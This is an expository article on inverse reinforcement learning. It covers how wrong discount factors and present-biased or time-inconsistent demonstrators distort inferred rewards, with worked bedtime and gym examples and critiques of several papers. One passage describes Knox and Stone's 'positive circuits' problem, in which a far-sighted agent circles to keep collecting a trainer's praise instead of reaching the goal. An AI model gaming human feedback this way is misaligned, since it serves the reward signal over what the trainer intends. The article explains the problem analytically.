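# Wrong Discount Factors and Time-Inconsistent Demonstrators in Reward Learning

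## What does a reward learner assume about how people value the future?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for each step of behaviour, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, designers do not know what reward to specify. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. IRL instead recovers a reward from examples of people doing the task. The largest published application that they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

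Most choices have later consequences, so anyone inferring preferences from behaviour has to assume how much people value later rewards relative to earlier ones. The usual assumptions are that people discount the future at a constant rate and that the analyst knows that rate, but either can be wrong.

### A decision, written down

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. For example, a person might decide at eleven in the evening whether to go to bed or watch another episode. The person's situation is the *state*, and going to bed and watching are the *actions*. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given only the current state and action. In this example, going to bed leads to a rested morning nine times in ten and a tired one otherwise, while watching the episode always leads to a tired morning. The *reward function*, R, assigns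 a number to each step, here 3 for the episode, 4 for a rested morning, and 0 for everything else. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "bed on 92 nights in 100".

To compare actions whose rewards arrive at different times, the model uses the *discounted return*, which is the reward now, plus γ times the reward one step later, plus γ² times the reward after that, and so on. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The *value* Q(s, a) of action a in state s is the discounted return a person can expect from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards.

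Watching the episode has value 3, and going to bed has value γ × 0.9 × 4, or 3.6γ. A person with γ = 0.9 values going to bed at 3.24 and does so, while a person with γ = 0.8 values it at 2.88 and watches the episode. Two people with identical tastes can therefore make different choices because one is slightly less patient, and an observer who sees only their behaviour may attribute the difference to taste.

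### From behaviour back to reward

IRL infers the reward function R from the policy of a *demonstrator*, the person or agent whose behaviour the learner observes. To do this, the algorithm inverts a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat three such models as standard because most current algorithms use one of them.

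The simplest is optimality: the demonstrator only ever takes actions with the highest value. *Softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann-rational choice, allows for mistakes by making better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a in state s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(α Q(s, b)) over all available actions b

α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. In the bedtime example with γ = 0.9, the person goes to bed on about 56% of nights if α is 1 and on about 92% if α is 10. Under the remaining model, *maximum causal entropy*, the demonstrator maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random. The resulting policy is also a softmax, but its values account for the randomness of the demonstrator's later choices. Skalse and Abate motivate this model with a traveller who sometimes makes mistakes, and so may prefer a direct train to a slightly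 faster route with several connections to miss.

Economists had earlier and independently developed almost the same mathematics, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They explain the randomness differently, by assuming that people choose optimally given circumstances the analyst cannot see. If those hidden circumstances follow a particular probability distribution, the choice probabilities follow the softmax formula. Rawat and Rust describe maximum causal entropy IRL as nearly identical to the economists' model under these assumptions, so many findings about what can be inferred from behaviour carry over from one field to the other.

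All three behavioural models contain γ, and researchers normally fix it before observing any behaviour. Economists often treat the discount factor as known, although some estimate it. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) finds that engineers across reinforcement learning typically treat γ as a given part of the problem or as a setting to tune. The paper also gives a practical reason for keeping γ low, which is that training becomes slow and unstable as γ approaches 1. That is a sensible basis for choosing γ in training software, but it isn't evidence of how patient a particular person is.

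### Three shapes of discounting

A *discount function* gives the weight of a reward at delay t. The constant factor γ gives *exponential discounting*, where the weight is γ^t. Economists have used the same formula for individual choice since Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, point out that Samuelson never claimed the formula was realistic, and that he called the assumption that people maximise a discounted sum of rewards "completely arbitrary". The formula caught on largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

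A discount factor implies a planning *horizon*. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. The horizon is about 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 100 for γ = 0.99. The cut-off is gradual, since at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away still has about a third of its full weight.

*Hyperbolic discounting* gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. The weight falls quickly at first and more slowly later. *Quasi-hyperbolic discounting* approximates this curve by giving an immediate reward weight 1 and a reward at any later delay t weight βδ^t. The long-run factor δ works like γ. The *present-bias factor* β, when it is below 1, reduces the weight of every later reward by the same proportion. *Present bias* is the resulting extra weight on immediate rewards, beyond steady impatience. Economists first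 used the formula to study altruism between generations. It became common in work on individual behaviour through papers such as Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, which studies consumers who tie up their savings to stop themselves from spending them.

| Discount function | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 10 | Delay 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
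| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.26 |

The exponential curve with γ = 0.9 and the hyperbolic curve with k = 0.1 are almost equal at a delay of one step, but at a hundred steps the hyperbolic weight is more than 3,000 times larger. An analyst who measured someone's patience over short delays and extrapolated with γ^t could be badly wrong about how much that person values the distant future.

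Under exponential discounting, each further step of waiting multiplies a reward's weight by the same γ. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the first step multiplies it by 1/2 and the tenth by 10/11, as Moghimi and colleagues work out. Hyperbolic weights also have no finite sum, so they have no counterpart to the 1/(1−γ) rule. Skalse and Abate (2025) therefore confine most of their results in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* to tasks that are certain to end.

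### 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow

Someone may prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, but also prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, even though one extra day of waiting earns ten dollars in both cases. The example comes from Frederick and colleagues, and many people recognise these preferences as their own.

If we take dollars as a stand-in for reward, no exponential discounter can have both preferences. An exponential discounter waits the extra day if 110 × γ exceeds 100, which holds when the daily γ is above about 0.91. The thirty-day delay before the second pair discounts both amounts equally, so the same condition applies. Hyperbolic discounting at k = 0.2 per day allows both preferences. Tomorrow's 110 dollars are worth 110/1.2, or about 92, so the person takes the 100 today. A month out, the comparison is 110/7.2 against 100/7, or about 15.3 against 14.3, so the person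 prefers to wait. The quasi-hyperbolic person in the table makes the same choices, because β lowers the value of tomorrow's reward relative to today's but affects day 30 and day 31 equally.

If the person's discount function stays the same, on day 30 they will want to drop the plan and take the 100 dollars. Such a person is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that they prefer one plan now and another when the moment arrives, even though they have learned nothing new. Skalse and Abate restate a result from the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such a change of mind. A time-inconsistent person's behavior depends on whether they foresee the change (a sophisticated agent) or not (a naive one).

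Frederick and colleagues call hyperbolic discounting the best documented departure from the standard model. In one study they describe, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need later to match 15 dollars now. The median answers were 20 dollars in a month, 50 in a year and 100 in ten years, which imply average annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. Experimenters have also found preference reversals in humans and pigeons.

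The evidence for hyperbolic discounting has gaps, however. In the reversal experiments that the review cites, people stated both preferences on the same day. Researchers did not bring them back a month later to see whether they switched, so inferring that people would abandon their plans requires assuming that their discount function does not change. The review also reports a study in which Daniel Read split a two-year wait into three eight-month pieces and found about the same discount rate in each. Read proposed that people discount more in total when a period is divided into smaller pieces, which can be mistaken for hyperbolic discounting. When the reviewers excluded studies with horizons of a year or less, the decline in discount rates disappeared.

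The evidence therefore seems to support steep discounting near the present better than it supports any exact curve. It is also doubtful that a person has a single curve. On average, Thaler's respondents wanted 60 dollars in a year in place of 15 now, but only 4,000 in place of 3,000, which implies a far lower discount rate for the larger sum. Even an IRL model with the right shape of curve makes a further assumption if it applies one discount function to every kind of reward.

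### Wrong factor, wrong shape

A mismatch between the behavioural model and the demonstrator's real behaviour is a *misspecification*, and discounting allows for two quite different ones.

A learner may assume the right form of discount function but the wrong discount factor. Suppose that the bedtime demonstrator discounts at γ = 0.9 with α = 10, and goes to bed on 92% of nights. A learner that knows α, and knows that the episode is worth 3, can deduce that going to bed is worth 3.24. (The learner needs a known value such as the episode's because many reward functions would otherwise fit the same behaviour, including any that differ by potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves behaviour at that γ unchanged.) Dividing 3.24 by 0.9 for the chance of a good night and by 0.9 for the delay gives 4, the correct value of a rested morning. If the learner instead assumes a discount factor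 γ′ of 0.5, it gets 7.2, overestimating the reward because it underestimates the demonstrator's patience.

The shape of the assumed discount function may also be wrong, in which case no choice of γ′ will work. At eleven in the evening, a demonstrator with the quasi-hyperbolic weights from the table values bed at 0.69 × 3.6, or about 2.5, and so chooses the episode, which is worth 3. One step earlier, say at lunch, both rewards lie in the future, so β reduces both equally and bed is worth nearly 20 percent more. The person might set the television to switch off at eleven and then override it. An exponential learner needs γ′ above 0.83 to explain the plan and below 0.83 to explain the override. To explain both, it would have to infer a reward that the person does not have, such as a fondness for setting timers.

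How much these errors matter depends on what the reward is for. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes *imitation learning*, which aims to copy an expert's behaviour, from *preference elicitation*, which aims to find out what the person wants. A wrong reward may do no harm in imitation learning. The learner that assumed γ′ = 0.5 and inferred a reward of 7.2 still predicts that the person chooses bed on exactly 92% of nights, because the error in the reward offsets the error in the discount factor.

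The offset fails when the learned reward is used for a different choice. Suppose a friend proposes an early swim, which the person values at 5 and which would rule out a rested morning. Both rewards arrive the next morning, so patience does not affect the choice, and the person would choose the swim over an expected 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from the rested morning. An assistant using the learned reward would compare 5 with 0.9 × 7.2, about 6.5, and decline the invitation.

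Economists who use dynamic discrete choice are mostly in the assistant's position. Rawat and Rust cite a model of the Danish car market that inferred buyers' preferences under very high taxes on new cars, then predicted that lower car taxes and a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off. Denmark had little experience of lower car taxes to check this prediction against, so it depends on the inferred preferences being right. Copying can run into the same problem when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns from city traffic and then has to drive in the country. A reward that merely fitted the city data may no longer produce good driving there.

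## Can a wrong discount factor improve what is learned?

When demonstrations are scarce, a learner that assumes too short a horizon can copy its demonstrator better than one that assumes the right horizon. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu found this in simulated tasks and offered a theoretical explanation in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They recommend choosing γ′ along with the reward by checking which value best predicts demonstrations held back from the learner.

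### Earlier reasons to look less far ahead

A decade earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone studied agents that learn from rewards given by a human trainer. Trainers tend to give more praise than criticism. If the task ends when the agent reaches a goal, a far-sighted agent may do better by moving in circles to keep collecting praise. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem.

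For example, suppose an agent expects 1 unit of praise for each of two more steps, then 5 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, finishing is worth about 6.9, while circling forever at 1 unit per step is worth 100. With γ = 0.5, finishing is worth 2.75 and circling only 2. Knox and Stone concluded that tasks that end at a goal need a low discount factor when the reward comes from a person. In a follow-up, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), they found that frequent praise could cause trouble even in tasks with no end, if the agent's updates were biased towards its local surroundings.

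The low discount factor here probably compensates for a misreading of the trainer's praise, an error that more data would not fix. A trainer who praises a step likely means that the step was good, not that the agent should collect as much praise as possible.

Scarce data are another reason to use a short horizon. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that plan using a model of the world estimated from limited experience. They generated 1,000 random decision processes with ten states and two actions each, and scored every plan at γ = 0.99. Agents with little data often did better by planning with a lower discount factor, and the best discount factor tended to rise with the amount of data. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to *overfitting*, or fitting chance patterns in a small sample along with the real one.

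### Fewer policies to choose between

Xu and colleagues apply the same explanation to IRL. A learner that has data from only some states must predict what the demonstrator would do in the rest. It finds a reward that explains the observed actions, then computes the best policy for that reward. If only a few policies could be optimal under the assumed γ′, the learner can make fewer wrong predictions.

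The bedtime example shows how γ′ limits which policies could be optimal. Suppose the learner knows that watching the episode is more rewarding in the moment than going to bed, but does not know the value of a rested morning. With γ′ = 0, the morning has no weight, so watching is the only optimal choice, while with γ′ = 0.9, either choice could be optimal, depending on the morning's value. Xu and colleagues show that the set of potentially optimal policies never shrinks as γ′ rises. In a task with 100 states and nine actions, their formula gives one such policy at γ′ = 0 and at least 10^91 as γ′ approaches 1, out of about 10^95 policies in total.

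This count depends on a strong restriction. Xu and colleagues consider only reward functions that all give the highest immediate reward in each state to the same action. The learner must therefore know that action for every state before it sees any behaviour. Without that knowledge, going to bed might be pleasant in itself, and both choices would be possible even at γ′ = 0. Jiang and colleagues, who treat the reward as known and vary only the transitions, had warned that if the reward could vary as well, every policy could be optimal at every discount factor. In IRL the reward is unknown, so the restriction assumes part of what the learner is supposed to infer.

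The tasks in Xu and colleagues' experiments do not satisfy the restriction either. Their rewards depend only on the state, so all nine actions in a state earn the same immediate reward and none is strictly best.

### The bound

The main theorem limits how much a learner can lose. The *loss* is the largest drop in value, over all starting states, from following the learned policy instead of the demonstrator's, with both policies scored using the true reward and the true γ. If the demonstrations cover N states, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is no more than the sum of two errors:

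horizon error = R_max × (γ − γ′) ÷ [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)]

estimation error = R_max × 2 ÷ (1 − γ′)² × √[ln(|S| × |Π| ÷ 2δ) ÷ 2N]

R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal under γ′. The horizon error comes from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it disappears when γ′ = γ. The estimation error comes from inferring the reward from incomplete demonstrations, and it shrinks as N grows. Raising γ′ toward γ reduces the horizon error but increases the estimation error, so Xu and colleagues expect some intermediate γ′ to work best.

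The horizon error is the maximum reward, R_max, times the difference between the two horizons, 1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−γ′). For γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.9, that is (100 − 10)R_max, or 90R_max. No policy can be worth more than 100R_max at γ = 0.99, so the horizon error alone allows for a loss of 90% of the maximum possible value.

The table shows both errors for a task with 100 states, half of them demonstrated, and δ = 0.05. The calculations use 1 as the number of possible policies throughout, which makes the bound as tight as possible. All figures are multiples of R_max.

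| γ′ | Horizon error | Estimation error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 2.1 | 100.1 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 53 | 143 |
| 0.99 | 0 | about 5,300 | about 5,300 |

A sum above 100 excludes no possible loss. The bound is lowest for a learner that never looks ahead, and even then it excludes almost none. Demonstrating all 100 states would reduce the lowest sum only to about 99.3. The theorem thus gives a direction for each error, but it can't be used to predict the size of the loss or to choose γ′. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) similarly criticizes the planning bounds of Jiang and others as loose and says they do not account for the structure of the environment.

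The table also suggests that the number of policies matters less than the explanation implies. With the number of policies fixed at 1, the estimation error grows 10,000-fold as γ′ rises from 0 to 0.99, because mistakes in the inferred reward add up over a longer horizon. Allowing all 9^100 policies would multiply the error by less than six.

The proof has problems too. It must show that the learner's estimate of the demonstrator's policy improves as N grows, so that estimation error shrinks with more data. A later version of the appendix instead derives an error threshold that grows with the square root of N. That version also leaves the estimated policy undefined in unvisited states, which is where overfitting would do harm. The theorem is best treated as a heuristic argument, so the experiments are the main evidence.

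### Gridworlds and objectworlds

Xu and colleagues tested two IRL algorithms on four kinds of task. In the two gridworlds, an agent moves around a board where a few goal squares are worth 1 and the rest 0. The simple version has 100 squares and four goals, and the hard one has 225 squares and six goals. In the two objectworlds, the reward depends on coloured objects scattered over 100 squares. The reward rule is linear in one and more complicated in the other. Every move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The researchers generated ten environments of each kind and counted the states in which the learned policy differed from the demonstrator's.

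One algorithm, linear programming IRL, searches for a reward that maximizes the margin by which the demonstrator's action beats the best alternative in each demonstrated state. For this algorithm, the true discount factor was 0.99. The other algorithm, maximum entropy IRL, is a forerunner of the maximum causal entropy model. It uses a fixed number of steps instead of a discount factor, and the true number was 20.

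In all four tasks, both algorithms had the lowest error count with a horizon shorter than the true one. With few demonstrations, errors fell as the assumed horizon grew, then rose steeply. Xu and colleagues plot the error counts but don't list the values, so the size of the gain is harder to judge than the pattern.

For linear programming IRL, the best γ′ started high when demonstrations were very sparse, dropped sharply as more arrived, and then rose gently, whereas the bound predicts that it only rises with more data. Xu and colleagues suggest that with almost no data the learner will estimate the policy badly whatever it assumes, so it gains more from a long horizon, which lets it extend what it has seen to nearby states. This explanation is plausible, but it was added to the theorem after the fact.

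Xu and colleagues used cross-validation to choose γ′ without knowing the right answer. They gave the learner 80% of the demonstrations and held back 20% for checking. They drew candidate discount factors at random between 0 and 0.99, learned a reward with each, and kept the discount factor and reward that made the fewest errors on the held-back states. The result was better than using the true value of 0.99, and almost as good as an "oracle" that trained on all the demonstrations and checked its choice against every state on the board. No candidate was above 0.99, so the experiments cover only learners that underestimate the demonstrator's patience.

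Several features of the set-up may have favoured short horizons:

- The goals in a gridworld are all worth the same, and the demonstrator heads for the nearest one. A much less patient demonstrator would take almost the same routes, so assuming impatience costs little.
- Xu and colleagues removed a penalty on large rewards from linear programming IRL, in order to isolate the effect of the horizon. Such penalties are a standard defence against overfitting, and a short horizon might add less when one is already in place.
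- Their version of that algorithm treats an unvisited state as a dead end, worth only its immediate reward. In a state where the agent could keep earning the same reward forever, this ignores half the value at γ′ = 0.5 and 99% of it at γ′ = 0.99. Some of the harm from a long horizon may come from this shortcut.
- For maximum entropy IRL, they collected new demonstrations for each horizon while holding the total number of demonstrated states constant. A budget of 100 states buys five walks of 20 steps or 20 walks of five steps, each from a random starting point. The shorter horizon therefore came with more varied starting points, which someone working from a fixed set of recordings would not get.

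Lowering the discount factor does not automatically help other algorithms either. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) tried it for learners that have a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of worse behaviour. Existing algorithms did significantly worse because the shorter horizon magnified their approximation errors, and the researchers had to correct for this first.

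### A better copy, with a worse reward

These results are consistent with *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, in which Skalse and Abate prove that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a badly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one when the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy. Xu and colleagues measure how many actions the learner gets right, in the same environment, when it has seen only part of the policy. A learner can get most of these actions right even if its inferred reward is far from the true one.

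One step in the proof by Xu and colleagues blurs this difference. It assumes that once the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy, the true reward will fit that policy even under the wrong γ′. This assumption can fail. In the bedtime example, the true rewards favour bed at γ = 0.9 but the episode at γ′ = 0.8, so a learner that assumes 0.8 has to reject the true reward to explain what it saw.

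Correcting the discount factor without relearning the reward can make predictions worse, because the learned reward depends on the discount factor assumed during learning. The learner that assumed γ′ = 0.5 inferred a value of 7.2 for the rested morning, and with γ′ = 0.5 it predicts the demonstrator's choices perfectly. If someone later finds out that the true γ is 0.9 and uses it with the same learned reward, the model predicts that the person would give up an episode worth up to 5.8 to go to bed, when the real limit is 3.24.

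According to MacGlashan and Littman in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (2015), the advantage of learning an expert's intentions over copying the expert's actions is good behaviour in unfamiliar states. Shortening the horizon moves IRL towards copying. When the demonstrations covered most of the board, linear programming IRL made few errors even with a very small γ′, since it could reproduce the demonstrator's moves one step at a time. A reward learned this way in effect marks the next move from each square, so it can guide an agent around the same board but may be of little use if the walls change.

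Cross-validation cannot detect this because the held-back states come from the same environment as the training data. Testing the reward itself would mean changing the environment, for example by altering where each action leads, and checking whether the learned reward still produced good behaviour. Xu and colleagues did not run such a test, so their advice is much better supported for predicting behaviour than for finding out what someone wants.

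The chosen γ′ also should not be read as a measure of the demonstrator's patience. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that more rewards fit the demonstrations when the discount factor is unknown, which makes recovering the true reward a separate and harder problem. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the demonstrator's discount factor was always 0.99, but the best γ′ fell and then rose as the number of demonstrations increased. An assistant that treated γ′ as the person's patience would wrongly conclude that the person had become less patient and then more patient.

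## How do people whose preferences shift over time plan?

So far the demonstrator has had a single discount factor, which the learner either knew or got wrong. Present-biased people don't have a single discount factor, so to account for their behavior, a learner needs some idea of how strong their present bias is and a model of how they plan.

### How strong is present bias?

Asking the same person twice, once in advance and once when an option has become immediate, is a better test than the same-day reversal experiments. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) followed participants as they made choices about tedious work, and ran a companion study about money. They found very little time inconsistency for money and considerably more for work.

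Choices between payments may hide present bias because people do not have to spend a payment on the day it arrives. Someone with savings can choose between 100 dollars today and 110 tomorrow based on interest rates, and spend the same amount today either way. Tedious work is unpleasant while people are doing it, so they can't as easily shift its effect to another day.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 estimates of the present-bias factor β from 28 articles. In all the studies, participants divided a budget of money or tasks between an earlier and a later date, at several rates of exchange. The earlier date was today for some budgets and in the future for others, which lets researchers separate β from the long-run discount factor δ. About 77% of the estimates were below 1, the direction of present bias. The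 table gives average values of β, excluding three unusually influential estimates.

| Method of averaging | All studies | Money | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for differences between studies | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Weighting by precision only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Correcting for selective reporting, by regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Correcting with a model of which results get published | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
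| Correcting by relying on the most precise studies | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Imai and colleagues conclude that β is close to 1 for money and about 0.90 to 0.93 for effort. The effort figure is fragile because it depends on 24 estimates from nine studies and because one of the three corrections removes nearly all of the present bias. In their published 2021 version, Imai, Rutter and Camerer also report that the difference between money and other rewards weakens after correction.

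Even β = 0.88 is a modest bias. Suppose someone with this bias has 50 tasks to do over two days, and the unpleasantness of a day's work grows with the square of the number of tasks. In advance, they would plan to do 25 each day. On the first morning, they would do 23 and leave 27 for the second day. If they had planned to wait for the later of two rewards one step apart, they would abandon the plan only if the later reward were less than about 14% better, since 1/0.88 is about 1.14. The bedtime viewer stayed up for another episode with β = 0.7, but would go to bed with β = 0.88, valuing bed at about 3.1 and the episode at 3. Average present bias therefore matters mainly when a choice is close. However, these averages mostly describe a "representative" participant, and some individuals are likely to be far more biased.

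The usual experiments may also understate present bias. Experimenters commonly carry out only one of a participant's choices, drawn at random, so any given choice may have no effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before the work. Present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain, as it is for most everyday choices.

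How long "now" lasts also matters. Imai and colleagues describe an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours removed much of the present bias. A model that divides time into days would treat this morning and this evening as equally immediate, so it could miss most of the effect.

### Preference or mistake?

People might also look present-biased without giving the present extra weight. The economists Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea argue that much of this pattern arises because delayed rewards are hard to value. In their experiments, people made similar errors when valuing payments that shrank by a stated percentage over several rounds but arrived immediately, so patience played no part.

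Such errors can look like present bias. Suppose someone's true discount factor is γ = 0.99, so a reward's weight is 0.99 after one step and 0.90 after ten. Unsure of the calculation, the person shifts each weight a quarter of the way towards a guess of 0.5, which gives 0.87 and 0.80. An immediate reward keeps its weight of 1 because it needs no calculation. Over these delays, the person looks almost exactly like a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.88.

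People may also neglect distant consequences because looking further ahead takes more and more mental work, according to Felso, Jain and Lieder in *Measuring the costs of planning*. They used a Bayesian form of IRL to estimate how mentally demanding planning was for each person, and found that people for whom it is more demanding may be more prone to both present bias and acting without a plan. This is an association, and they call for experiments that vary how demanding planning is to test whether this causes present bias.

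The cause matters to a learner because each explanation predicts different behavior in a new situation. If the person miscalculates, doing the sum for them should change their choice. If planning is tiring, laying out the consequences should help. A person who gives extra weight to the present may understand all of this and still take the immediate reward, but might welcome a chance to commit in advance. Some people sign up for savings accounts and work contracts that restrict their later choices, which is hard to explain as an arithmetic error. A learner that confuses preferences with mistakes will either "correct" something the person wants or build a mistake into the reward.

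The causes can also act together, and none of the averages above can separate them. The models in the rest of this section assume that the preference really shifts and predict how a person with such a preference would act.

### Why only exponential discounters keep to their plans

Strotz's theorem, that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind, has a short proof. Let d(t) be the weight of a reward at delay t, with d(0) = 1. Choose two rewards, x at delay t and y one step later, so that the person is exactly indifferent between them:

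d(t) × x = d(t+1) × y

After t steps have passed, x is available immediately and y is one step away. A consistent person must still be indifferent, so x = d(1) × y. (Otherwise, a slight change to one reward would produce a strict preference that later reversed.) Combining the two equations gives d(t+1) = d(1) × d(t) for every t. Each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, d(1), which is exponential discounting.

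If the ratio between successive weights changes with delay, as it does in hyperbolic discounting, some pair of rewards will produce a reversal like the one between 100 and 110 dollars. The reversal occurs when the smaller reward divided by the larger falls between two of these ratios.

The theorem assumes that weights depend only on delay. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) also lets them depend on the agent's age, and shows that an agent is consistent if and only if its later weights are always a rescaling of its original ones. Someone who cares equally about every day until a fixed retirement date, and not at all about the days after it, meets this condition. If someone always cares about only the next thirty days, a new day enters the window every morning, so the condition fails.

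Slight inconsistency does limited damage. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the value an agent loses, judged by its original standards, is at most roughly the sum of the changes in its discount weights from one step to the next. Rounding errors in a discount factor are therefore harmless, but small changes can add up over a long task. Lattimore and Hutter also construct an example in which the loss comes close to the upper bound.

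### Three ways to approach a gym

If an agent's preferences change over time, "the best policy" is ambiguous. In their paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent deciding whether to use a gym. It can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. If it buys the membership, it can then exercise, for −16, or go home, for 0. Exercising brings a reward of 30 one step later. The agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t).

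Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. At the gym door, the effort of exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home.

What happens depends on how the agent deals with this change:

- A *resolute* agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start. At time t, it values an action as d(t) times the immediate reward, plus the later rewards of the best plan with weights d(t+1), d(t+2) and so on.
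- A *naive* agent makes a new plan at every step and assumes that it will follow it. It gives the immediate reward a weight of 1, and adds the later rewards of the best plan with weights d(1), d(2) and so on.
- A *sophisticated* agent uses the same weights as the naive one, but applies them to the rewards of what it will really do later.

| Agent | Value of buying, at the start | Value of exercising, at the door | Behaviour |
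|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 | Buys and exercises |
| Naive | 1 | −1 | Buys, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | −1 | −1 | Goes home without buying |

(The formula that Skalse and Abate print for the resolute agent omits the weight d(t) on the immediate reward. Without it, exercise at the door would be worth −6 and the resolute agent would go home, contrary to their own description.)

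These outcomes are worth 1, −1 and 0 by the agent's initial preferences. The sophisticated agent avoids buying a membership it won't use, but it still doesn't exercise. At the start, it would pay up to 1 for a contract that forced it to exercise after buying the membership. A naive agent would see no point in the contract because it expects to exercise anyway. With exponential discounting, all three agents would behave identically.

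A resolute agent needs to keep track of time. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent chooses between 2 now and 3 a step later. If the task begins with this choice, the agent takes the 2, because the later 3 is discounted to 3/2. If the agent reaches the same choice after two steps, the 2 is discounted to 2/3 and the 3 to 3/4, so it waits for the 3. Observers who recorded only the state and the action would see the agent act differently in the same state.

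Engineers who train programs with hyperbolic discounting usually want resolute behaviour. Moghimi and colleagues call this "time-consistent", a confusing term here because the policy stays the same but the preference does not. Their program, whose choices can depend on time, outperformed an earlier method that did not allow this. A program can follow its original plan because it never reconsiders. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, object that an agent that does reconsider cannot sustain such a plan. Their objection seems right for most people at the gym door, unless they have some way to bind themselves.

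### Partly naive, and sometimes careless

*Partially naive* agents expect their preferences to shift but underestimate by how much. Economists usually describe them with quasi-hyperbolic discounting and a second number, the β that the agent expects its later selves to have. The agent is sophisticated if this expected β equals the true β, naive if it equals 1, and partially naive if it lies in between.

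In the gym example with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 at the door, so the agent goes home. It would exercise if its β were above 16/30, or about 0.53. An agent that expects its later β to be 0.52 therefore foresees going home and doesn't buy, while one that expects 0.55 buys and then goes home, as a fully naive agent would. When a choice is near a threshold, a small error in predicting one's own β can have the same effect as complete naivety.

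Cerrone and co-authors (2026) measured both present bias and how well people predict it. Participants in their online experiment chose to complete 14% fewer tasks but had predicted only 10% fewer, so they foresaw most of their present bias. The results also suggest that self-knowledge can differ between money and effort, and that assuming it is the same for both can distort the estimates. A learner might then need a separate naivety parameter for each kind of reward, as well as a separate β.

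Skalse and Abate do not say which of their three agents best fits people, but they turn all three into softmax models. At α = 1, the naive agent buys a membership 73% of the time and the sophisticated agent does so 27% of the time.

The sophisticated softmax agent predicts its later choices as if it never made mistakes, but at the door it exercises by mistake 27% of the time. Judged from the starting point, each such mistake adds 2 to the value of having bought, so buying is actually worth about −1 + 0.27 × 2 = −0.46. An agent that accounted for these mistakes would buy 39% of the time instead of 27%. If a person plans this way, a learner whose model ignores the mistakes has to explain the extra purchases some other way, perhaps by inferring that the person likes gyms.

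### A game between successive selves

Sophisticated planning works like a game in which each moment's self is a separate player. Each player controls one action and has its own discount weights, measured from its own present. A policy is sophisticated if no player would gain by changing its action while the others kept to theirs. Game theorists call such a policy a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*.

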